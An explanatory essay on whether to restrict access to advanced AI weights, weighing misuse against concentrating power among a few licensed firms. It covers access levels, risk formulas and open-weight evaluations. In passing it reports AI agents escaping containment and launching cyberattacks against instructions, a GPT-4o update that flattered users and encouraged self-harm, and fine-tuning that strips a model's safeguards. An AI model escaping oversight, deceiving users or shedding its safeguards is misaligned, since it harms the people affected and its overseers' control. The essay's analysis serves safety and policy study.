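# Restricting access to the code and weights of advanced AI models, and the risk of concentrating power in a few licensed firms

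## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

An advanced AI model is a set of computer files. Restricting access to it means limiting who may hold those files, who may use the model, or both. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how far such limits should go. Some fear that criminals and hostile states will get models that can help them attack computer networks or build weapons, while others fear that only a few companies, and the governments that supervise them, will hold such models at all.

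Some people fear both misuse and concentrated power. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) said that freely downloadable models help share power and speed up safety research. He also warned that nobody can keep such models from people who mean harm, and that a couple of countries and a few companies might one day use very powerful AI to dominate everyone else.

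### What a model consists of

The general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the billions or even trillions of numbers used in those calculations. During training, a program runs huge quantities of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output improves.

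Several other components accompany the weights. The architecture is the code that defines the network's structure, including its layers and their connections. Inference code loads the weights into that structure and runs the model on a request. Training code uses training data to produce the weights. Engineers also keep much of their knowledge in their heads and notebooks, such as which settings worked, how they cleaned the data and which experiments failed.

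According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a model's weights and architecture are enough to run it, since a programmer can easily write new inference code or have a chatbot write it. Microsoft researchers once withheld only the part of this code that generates replies when they published their chatbot DialoGPT, because the model often produced offensive text. Users could find substitutes online, as Shevlane points out in *Structured Access* (2022). Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, which can add skills or remove safeguards.

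Training code alone is much less useful than the weights. Repeating the training also requires the data and an enormous amount of computing power. In 2023, only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups had enough computing power to train the strongest models. Disputes about access are therefore mainly about the weights, even when a proposal refers to "source code".

Developers often call a model open source when they have published only its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, requires more, including a description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included that description. "Open-weight" is the more precise term for a model whose weights anyone may download, whatever else the developer withholds.

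### Why weights cost so much to make and so little to copy

Most of the money spent developing a model goes to finding out what works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. A competitor that learns which methods worked for the leader can skip much of this work. Spending has grown a great deal since 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though this presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

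Copying a trained model takes a few hours. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit connection could download it in about three and a half hours.

Running the copy is harder. In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues priced the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. It needs at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. A user could instead pay a hosting service about $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of a dozen newer chips that cost about $32,000 each. These prices keep most individuals from running the largest models at home, but they are a much smaller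 obstacle to a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group, any of which can also rent the machines. Small models distilled from large ones (trained on their outputs) can run on a personal computer.

### Levels of access

A developer can keep a model secret, make it fully public, or choose one of several arrangements in between. Solaiman (2023) set out six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* and described the choice among them as a tension between concentrating power and limiting risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey with contributions from over 100 experts. The levels differ most in what the developer can still do once outsiders have access.

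| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Can the developer monitor use? | Refuse users? | Repair faults? | Withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service, free or paid | Send requests and receive answers; sometimes fine-tune the model on the developer's machines | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Controlled research access | Run approved tests, including tests of the model's inner workings | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes | Yes |
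| Download for approved recipients | Run and alter their own copy | No | Only before handing over the copy | Only where recipients install the update | Only if recipients delete their copies |
| Open weights | Anyone can run, alter and pass on the model | No | No | Only where users install the update | No |
| Fully open (weights, code and data) | Anyone can also study the data and repeat the training | No | No | Only where users install the update | No |

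Shevlane calls these controlled arrangements *structured access*. A file of weights is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, while a service lets them use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information.

Shevlane argues that to restrict access effectively, a developer must control how a model is used and also whether users can modify or reproduce it. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. To keep a language model out of medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane doubts that developers could achieve the same by publishing only some parts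 of a model, because users would have either too little to run it or enough to run it for any purpose. Developers can try to lock downloaded copies, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, but Shevlane considers this difficult on a machine the user owns.

Outside scientists can still study a model under these conditions. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. Approved researchers could also have deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others copy the model.

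Under structured access, customers can use a model's answers to train a rival, and capping the number of requests slows this but doesn't rule it out. Structured access also gives power to whoever decides on access. Shevlane responds to this objection by suggesting that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and require developers to admit outside researchers. That would move the power from the company to whoever sets the rules.

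### Why publication cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights and more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but users would not have had to install it.

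Websites that host models can take them down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual users. Takedowns don't remove copies on private drives or other sites, and people who exploit a flaw in a model have good reason to avoid the corrected version. Legal terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Because publishing the weights is irreversible, a cautious developer can first release a model to progressively larger groups and watch for problems.

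Closed weights can also leak, so a restriction on access is only as effective as the security around the files. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Publication is also appealing partly because it is permanent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that users can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and that they have a base no provider can change or discontinue. If a developer could recall every copy of a dangerous model, it could also recall a model that a hospital or newspaper depended on.

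### Bans, tests, licences and export controls

In public debate, people often conflate four kinds of rule that would affect the same company quite differently. Suppose a firm wants to train a model stronger than any yet published.

- **A ban on open weights** would let the firm train the model, use it and sell access to it. The firm could not publish the weights. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined it, by Mozilla's account.
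- **Mandatory testing before release** would oblige the firm to test the model, or to submit it to examiners, before outsiders could use it. A model that met the standard could then go out in any form, open weights included. The White House has a review of this general kind, but it is voluntary. It covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.
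- **A licence to develop** would apply much earlier. Without official permission the firm could not lawfully begin training, or could not keep the finished weights. The authority could attach conditions to that permission, such as standards of security or a duty to share the proceeds.
- **Export control** would leave the firm free at home but require a permit before it sent weights, or the chips that train them, to certain countries or buyers. Weights on a public website are available in every country, so a strict control on exporting weights would amount to a ban on publishing them unless the rule exempted published models.

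A government can adopt one of these policies without the others. The European Union's AI Act neither bans open weights nor requires a license to develop models, but its accompanying voluntary code of practice recommends core safety measures before release for both open and closed models.

The word "licence" causes some confusion because it also refers to the copyright terms that come with a published model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for example, required very large businesses to display the model's name in their products. Such terms are an agreement between developer and user and involve no official permission.

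### Who holds the strongest models in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models belong to American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which do not release these models' weights. The best open-weight models come mostly from China. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

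Other measurements give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. The lag appears longer for cyberattack and defence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about equal in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

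Estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests are probably more accurate. None of these comparisons include unreleased models, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

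## Why limit who can hold the most capable models?

Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, is one of the fullest arguments for restriction. It deals with AI systems much more capable than those of that year. Bengio calls a system superhuman if it outperforms people across a vast range of tasks, and "superdangerous" if it would also pose a significant threat to humanity once it had a harmful goal. Skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or inventing new technology could make a system that dangerous.

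### Power and access

According to Bengio, the danger of a technology depends on how powerful it is, how far it can act by itself and how many people can use it. Nuclear weapons are enormously powerful, but very few people can get the material and equipment to build one. Anyone can download software, and because chatbots take instructions in ordinary language, users don't need to know how to program. Software as destructive as a nuclear weapon would be more dangerous than the weapon itself, because far more people could get it and use it.

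Bengio argues that such a system would be dangerous even if only a few people used it to do harm. In an earlier essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he pointed out that people driven by hatred, psychosis or violent cults already exist but rarely have the means to cause a catastrophe. A publicly available recipe for a dangerous AI could change that. Each additional holder adds some chance of malice, and also of error, since well-meaning owners might cause a disaster too. Bengio imagines, for example, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks that comes to treat people as obstacles.

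Bengio therefore suggests keeping secret the code and weights of large general-purpose systems that someone could turn into weapons, along with some of the engineering tricks behind them. Ideally, neutral international organisations would hold them. Ownership would be restricted, but everyone would share the profits. He rejects the more drastic remedy of a world government that watches every citizen, because he expects it would care mostly about staying in power and would fail to prevent AI disasters anyway.

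The restriction would cover only superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe". Bengio thinks that a large and varied set of safe systems would help to defend against dangerous ones. As worded, this is narrower than a ban on open weights, but its reach depends on who has to prove what. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. But in 2024 he wrote, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that nobody knew how to make a human-level or superhuman AI behave as its developers intend. If that is still true, no superhuman system can meet the requirement. The developer of an open-weight model would have to show even more. Users can bypass a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, as Özcan and colleagues note,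 so the developer would have to show that the model stays safe however others modify it.

Bengio worries most that someone could find a better algorithm, run it with the data and computing power that large companies already have, and suddenly get a system far ahead of every other. He writes that its handlers would then have "something like dynamite in their hands". He wants them to be ethical and rigorously trained, and he wants a committee to decide what to ask the system in its first tests. Limiting access would slow progress, which he thinks may be good because institutions would have longer to adapt.

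A sudden jump in capability is a better argument for secrecy in the first months than for permanent secrecy, because part of the reason for holding back disappears once several developers have caught up and defenders have had time to prepare. After such a jump, who holds the model also matters more than how many do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), an economic model of competition between developers, compares two situations. If every developer can cause a disaster independently, the chances of avoiding one multiply, so ten developers who are each 95% safe would be only about 60% safe as a group. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, the group is 95% safe however many compete. Just after a sudden jump, only one developer has the dangerous system, so safety depends almost entirely on how careful that developer is, unless the weights are published and everyone gets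 the same system.

### Bengio's formula

Bengio asks readers of the FAQ to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its rules.

- **PA** is the chance that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- **PB** is the chance that, if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
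- **PC** is the chance that, if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **PD** is the chance that existing defences will protect us even if someone does one of these things.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The term (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that nobody gives either kind of instruction, if the two are independent. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody does. The last term is the chance that the defences fail.

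Suppose, for illustration, that PA is 50%, PB is 50%, PC is 60% and PD is 80%. The chance that nobody gives a dangerous instruction is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so the chance that somebody does is 80%. The risk of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8%. Eliminating malice would lower the risk only to 6%, because accidents would remain. Improving the defences from 80% to 90% would instead halve the original risk, to 4%.

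Bengio recommends multiplying the factors within each set of estimates and then averaging the results. If one expert puts each of the three factors at 90% and another puts each at 10%, their results are 73% and 0.1%, which average about 36%. Averaging their estimates first would give 50% for each factor and a risk of only 12.5%. Both methods rely on opinions, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that polls of experts are an important signal but not enough, alone, to drive policy.

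### What a thousandfold cut in access would achieve

Bengio adds that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost the same factor. He doesn't show the calculation, but a simple model can test the claim.

Suppose N people or organisations hold a dangerous model, and each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe with it over some period, despite everyone else's defences. If these chances are independent, the chance that nobody causes one is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one holder does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table compares a million holders with a thousand. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured p.

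| Chance p that one holder causes a catastrophe | Risk with 1,000,000 holders | Risk with 1,000 holders | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.1% | about 630-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | about 100-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | about 10-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | about 1.6-fold |

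Bengio's remark holds when p is small enough that even a million holders would probably cause no catastrophe. The risk is then close to N × p, so it falls almost in proportion to N. The worked example meets this condition, since the risk once superhuman AI exists is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If a million holders create that risk, a thousand would create a risk of about 0.017%, roughly 920 times less.

When p is larger, a catastrophe among a million holders is almost certain, and cutting their number to a thousand may still leave a high risk. If p is one in ten thousand, a regulator aiming for a 0.1% risk could admit only ten holders. The more dangerous each holder is, the fewer a regulator can admit, and the more power each of them has. A longer period also raises p. A chance of one in a million per year becomes about one in 100,000 over a decade, and cutting the number of holders from a million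 to a thousand then reduces the risk 100-fold instead of 630-fold.

The calculation also assumes that nobody steals the weights. In the one-in-a-million case, if there is a 1% chance that the weights leak and all million people get them, the reduction falls from about 630-fold to 86-fold. With a 10% chance, it is only about tenfold. Good security may therefore do more for safety than a shorter list of licence holders.

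Another assumption is that the remaining holders are no more dangerous than the average original holder. Vetting should make them safer, since it would turn away terrorists and careless amateurs. But licensed companies would run the model on far more computers than an ordinary user could, and they might cut corners on safety to beat their rivals. If each of the thousand were a thousand times as dangerous as the average member of the original million, restriction would not reduce the total risk.

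The least realistic assumption is that copies fail independently. Copies of one model share its hidden faults, so they could all fail in the same way, whether there are a thousand or a million. In the extreme case, where all copies fail together or not at all, the risk is p, the same as for a single copy, regardless of how many people hold one.

Holders and developers can also learn from failures. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses groups of AI systems under one developer, considers the same formula and rejects it partly for this reason. In its simplest example, the developer shuts down all its systems after the first clear attempt to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success and that every failure is visible. If the developer can withdraw the model after the first failure,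 the risk is 10%. If 20 attackers each have a copy that nobody can take away, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Restriction therefore has a benefit beyond reducing the number of holders, although society could also improve its defences after a failed attack with an open model.

### Would good AIs defeat bad ones?

Opponents of restriction answer that wide access would strengthen the defenders. Sam Altman made this argument when OpenAI was starting as a research laboratory. In remarks quoted by Elektor Magazine, he said that people protect themselves from villains because most humans are good, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He preferred this to a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

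Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he argued for open AI in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He wanted the technology to be as open as possible so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He said that if someone built a harmful AI, smarter good ones would take it down, much as police and armies deal with violent people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were open. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force.

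Publishing weights gives well-meaning and malicious people the same model at the same time, so defenders need some other advantage. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that this advantage would be computing power, because governments and large institutions could run similar models on more machines and so stop less well-equipped attackers. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use the models to keep themselves in power.

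Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, which proposes basing safety on a balance of power. He writes that hoping an absolute power will look after humanity has not turned out well in the past.

Bengio's 2024 essay answers the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He doubts that an owner's goodwill guarantees good behaviour by the AI. Having more good owners is less reassuring if their own AIs attack others. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay came out. In the UN speech, Bengio said that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks against instructions.

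Bengio also argues that the side with more AIs can lose if attacking is easier than defending. A hostile AI could choose the weapon that favours it most. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop in secret and release all at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while the disease spread. He thinks armies have rarely used such weapons mainly because they could infect their own side, a risk that wouldn't deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity. Even very good defences can fail against repeated attacks. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks will get through. Adding defenders reduces this risk only if it improves the chance of stopping each attack.

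The strength of this answer depends on the kind of attack. Defenders with a capable model can find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them, so wide access could help them a great deal. They have fewer ways to prepare for a new pathogen. In the model above, a million holders would be as safe as a thousand only if wide access made each of them a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe. That is conceivable for attacks that a software update can block, but much harder to believe for an engineered epidemic. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, says the report emphasises both dangers. How much published weights add to them is a separate, empirical question.

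Bengio accepts part of his opponents' argument. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would share their progress. If one produced a hostile AI, it would face several good ones of at least equal ability. The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret so that attackers couldn't design around them.

The dispute is therefore partly about how many defenders there should be and who picks them. A small network leaves out hospitals, volunteer software developers and most universities, which also have systems to protect. Bengio concedes that secrecy would slow defensive research, but expects hostile groups working in secret to have less money and fewer top scientists.

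### Nuclear material and virus sequences

In his FAQ, Bengio quotes Hinton, who asked how you would feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons. The comparison was still in use in September 2026, when Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

People can benefit from a technology without holding it. Households, for example, use electricity from nuclear reactors without owning uranium. Bengio points out that democracies monitor nuclear material and large flows of money without spying on everyone.

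The comparison with nuclear controls is a poor guide to enforcement. Those controls depend on scarce material, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Bengio has discussed chips that would run only code approved by an authority both sides had chosen, but he warns that this isn't sufficient if the weights leak, because running or fine-tuning a finished model is cheap and doesn't require the latest hardware.

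A single nuclear bomb can destroy a city or a region, while Bengio fears that a rogue AI could threaten people everywhere. AI also has more widespread benefits. Few people have a peaceful use for a bomb, but a model that helps a criminal break into a network can also help the network's owner secure it. Keeping a general-purpose model from the public therefore prevents beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

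In 2024 Bengio asked whether anyone who had the genetic sequence of a very dangerous virus should make it public. He suggested that people who find the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the weights of human-level AI. The comparison fits because sequences and weights are both files that anyone can copy once they are published, which makes them impossible to take back.

Scientists have sometimes published information that could be misused, including the genomes of the smallpox virus and the 1918 influenza virus. When researchers released the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, vaccine developers could start work within days. Whether to publish a sequence depends on how much it helps defenders and what else an attacker would need. Turning a sequence into a virus requires a laboratory and considerable skill, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse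 suspicious customers. An attacker who has an AI model's weights, however, needs only computers to run it, and can rent them.

Controls at the laboratory stage could replace secrecy or supplement it. Bengio himself suggests making it harder for unregistered people to order synthetic biological products. Such a rule would help against a dangerous sequence from any source, including an AI, without limiting access to models, but it would not help against cyberattacks.

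Specialists can often tell from a virus's history how dangerous it is, whereas developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and later fine-tuning may bring out abilities they missed. This is a good reason to test thoroughly before publication, but it doesn't show that every strong model is too dangerous to publish. Bengio thought that openly releasing the models of 2024 was plausibly more helpful than harmful to safety, because academics could study them and they weren't yet powerful enough for a catastrophe. He objected to letting company executives decide when that had changed, and wanted democratically chosen governments to decide instead. In July 2025, Zuckerberg accepted that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source (Fortune, 2025).

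### Abuse by the licence holders

Bengio's poll is about disasters from rogue AIs, and in his remark about a thousandfold cut he treats fewer holders as simply better. The formula has no term for the harm licensed holders might do to others with a system that obeys them perfectly, a danger that probably grows as the number of holders falls.

Even a small risk from concentrating power would change the result. If p is one in a million, cutting the number of holders from a million to a thousand lowers the risk from 63% to 0.1%. If the cut also creates a 1% chance that a licence holder, or the state that supervises it, uses the system to seize power, the total risk is about 1.1%, and the reduction is 57-fold instead of 630-fold. Restriction still looks worthwhile with these invented figures, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from a possible seizure of power.

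Within months of the FAQ, Bengio acknowledged in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that licensing and limits on open-source distribution could leave those in charge of a few laboratories with "dangerously excessive power". In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (December 2025), he listed concentration of power among strong actors as a catastrophic risk alongside destruction by weak actors and loss of control over AI. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the transition to advanced AI could go wrong, makes the related point that restricting models to governments or trusted parties could help to prevent one bad outcome and make another worse. A regulator who took both dangers into account would look for the number of holders that minimizes the combined risk, which need not be the smallest number possible.

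## How much danger does publishing a model's weights add?

A criminal who downloads a model might have got the same help from a closed model, an older open one or a search engine. The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond what those sources already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for assessing this risk one threat at a time.

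### The marginal-risk test

One of their worked examples is the automated search for flaws in software, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair.

1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states, and their resources differ greatly.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers have used automated tools for years. "Fuzzing" programs, for example, feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them.
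3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies can run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws. They also layer their defences so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 the team knew of no case in which criminals had successfully automated the search with an open model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, but a request to find flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a security engineer or a thief.
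5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Language models had already helped a popular fuzzing tool to test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance towards attack.

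Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk here, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a phone or laptop, and the images had already harmed people. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

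The test also explains why researchers had disagreed so much. The team applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. A study might show that an open model can describe a dangerous pathogen, for instance, without checking whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

A weakness of the method is that the baseline changes as new models are released. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, it would rise by 63% in total. A developer can also pass the test only because a competitor published a similar model first, which came close to happening when OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

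### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether a model refused dangerous requests. Such tests are a poor guide to the risk after release, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with further training. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

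The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training methods, they produced a version that refused almost nothing, then made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

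The results below draw on both this study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Score of human experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer; the modified version beat the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models scored between these two figures |
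| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | All models scored lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | All models scored lower |

The first row shows why refusal tests can mislead. The released model looked harmless on those questions, although it had most of the knowledge needed to answer them.

gpt-oss came closest to o3 on practical know-how, the things laboratory workers learn by experience and rarely write down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 percentage points below o3 on this test. That agrees with the model card, in which OpenAI ranks o3 first. But Wallace and colleagues, who worked with a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, write that their biology-trained model scored one point higher than o3. Since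 the margin of error on some of these tests is several points, the two were about level. On the other biology tests in the study, o3 was ahead.

The hacking version did less well, scoring three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising ideas. These weaknesses have little to do with hacking, and general progress in AI would tend to fix them.

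Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss's weights might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. They may have overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because they didn't give those models the same extra training. On the other hand, most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and a real attacker might have better data or tools. OpenAI was also testing its own product, though it asked the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as most urgent.

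The baseline changed during the tests. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on SecureBio's tests. Then Alibaba and Moonshot published stronger models, and OpenAI found that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced what open models could do in biology. Its marginal risk had fallen although the model was no safer, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to also consider a model's absolute danger.

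### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers could lower the risk by leaving the most dangerous material out of a model's training data. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, roughly halving the text it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more thoroughly. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full set of text and others on a set without documents about dangerous biology. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The strictest version of the filter discarded every document the program flagged, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and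 put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still did poorly on questions about dangerous biology. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models given safeguards only after training, and they were no worse at unrelated subjects.

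Filtering also held up better under harmless further training. Training on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of the best safeguards that developers can add after training, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge. This is an advantage because ordinary customers can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

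The filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. None of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with information in the prompt. They point out, however, that an attacker who can already look up the information may gain little from having a model read it.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to the strongest models. The study's models were small and weak, and its questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what a biological attack would require. Each retraining attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI had assumed for its attacker. Filtering could therefore stop an amateur but fail against a well-funded laboratory.

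Casper and colleagues reviewed this and other studies, and suggest that filtering works when developers remove a whole area of science but does little to prevent simpler behaviour such as toxic language. Nobody yet knows whether it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering may also remove useful abilities, and that there is little evidence on how well any of these protections work outside the laboratory.

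### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

Open models improved quickly at hacking in the year after gpt-oss. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Its findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards and security were mixed.

Later in July, just before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models produced a full exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study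 shows*, reports overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% on average for the top American models.

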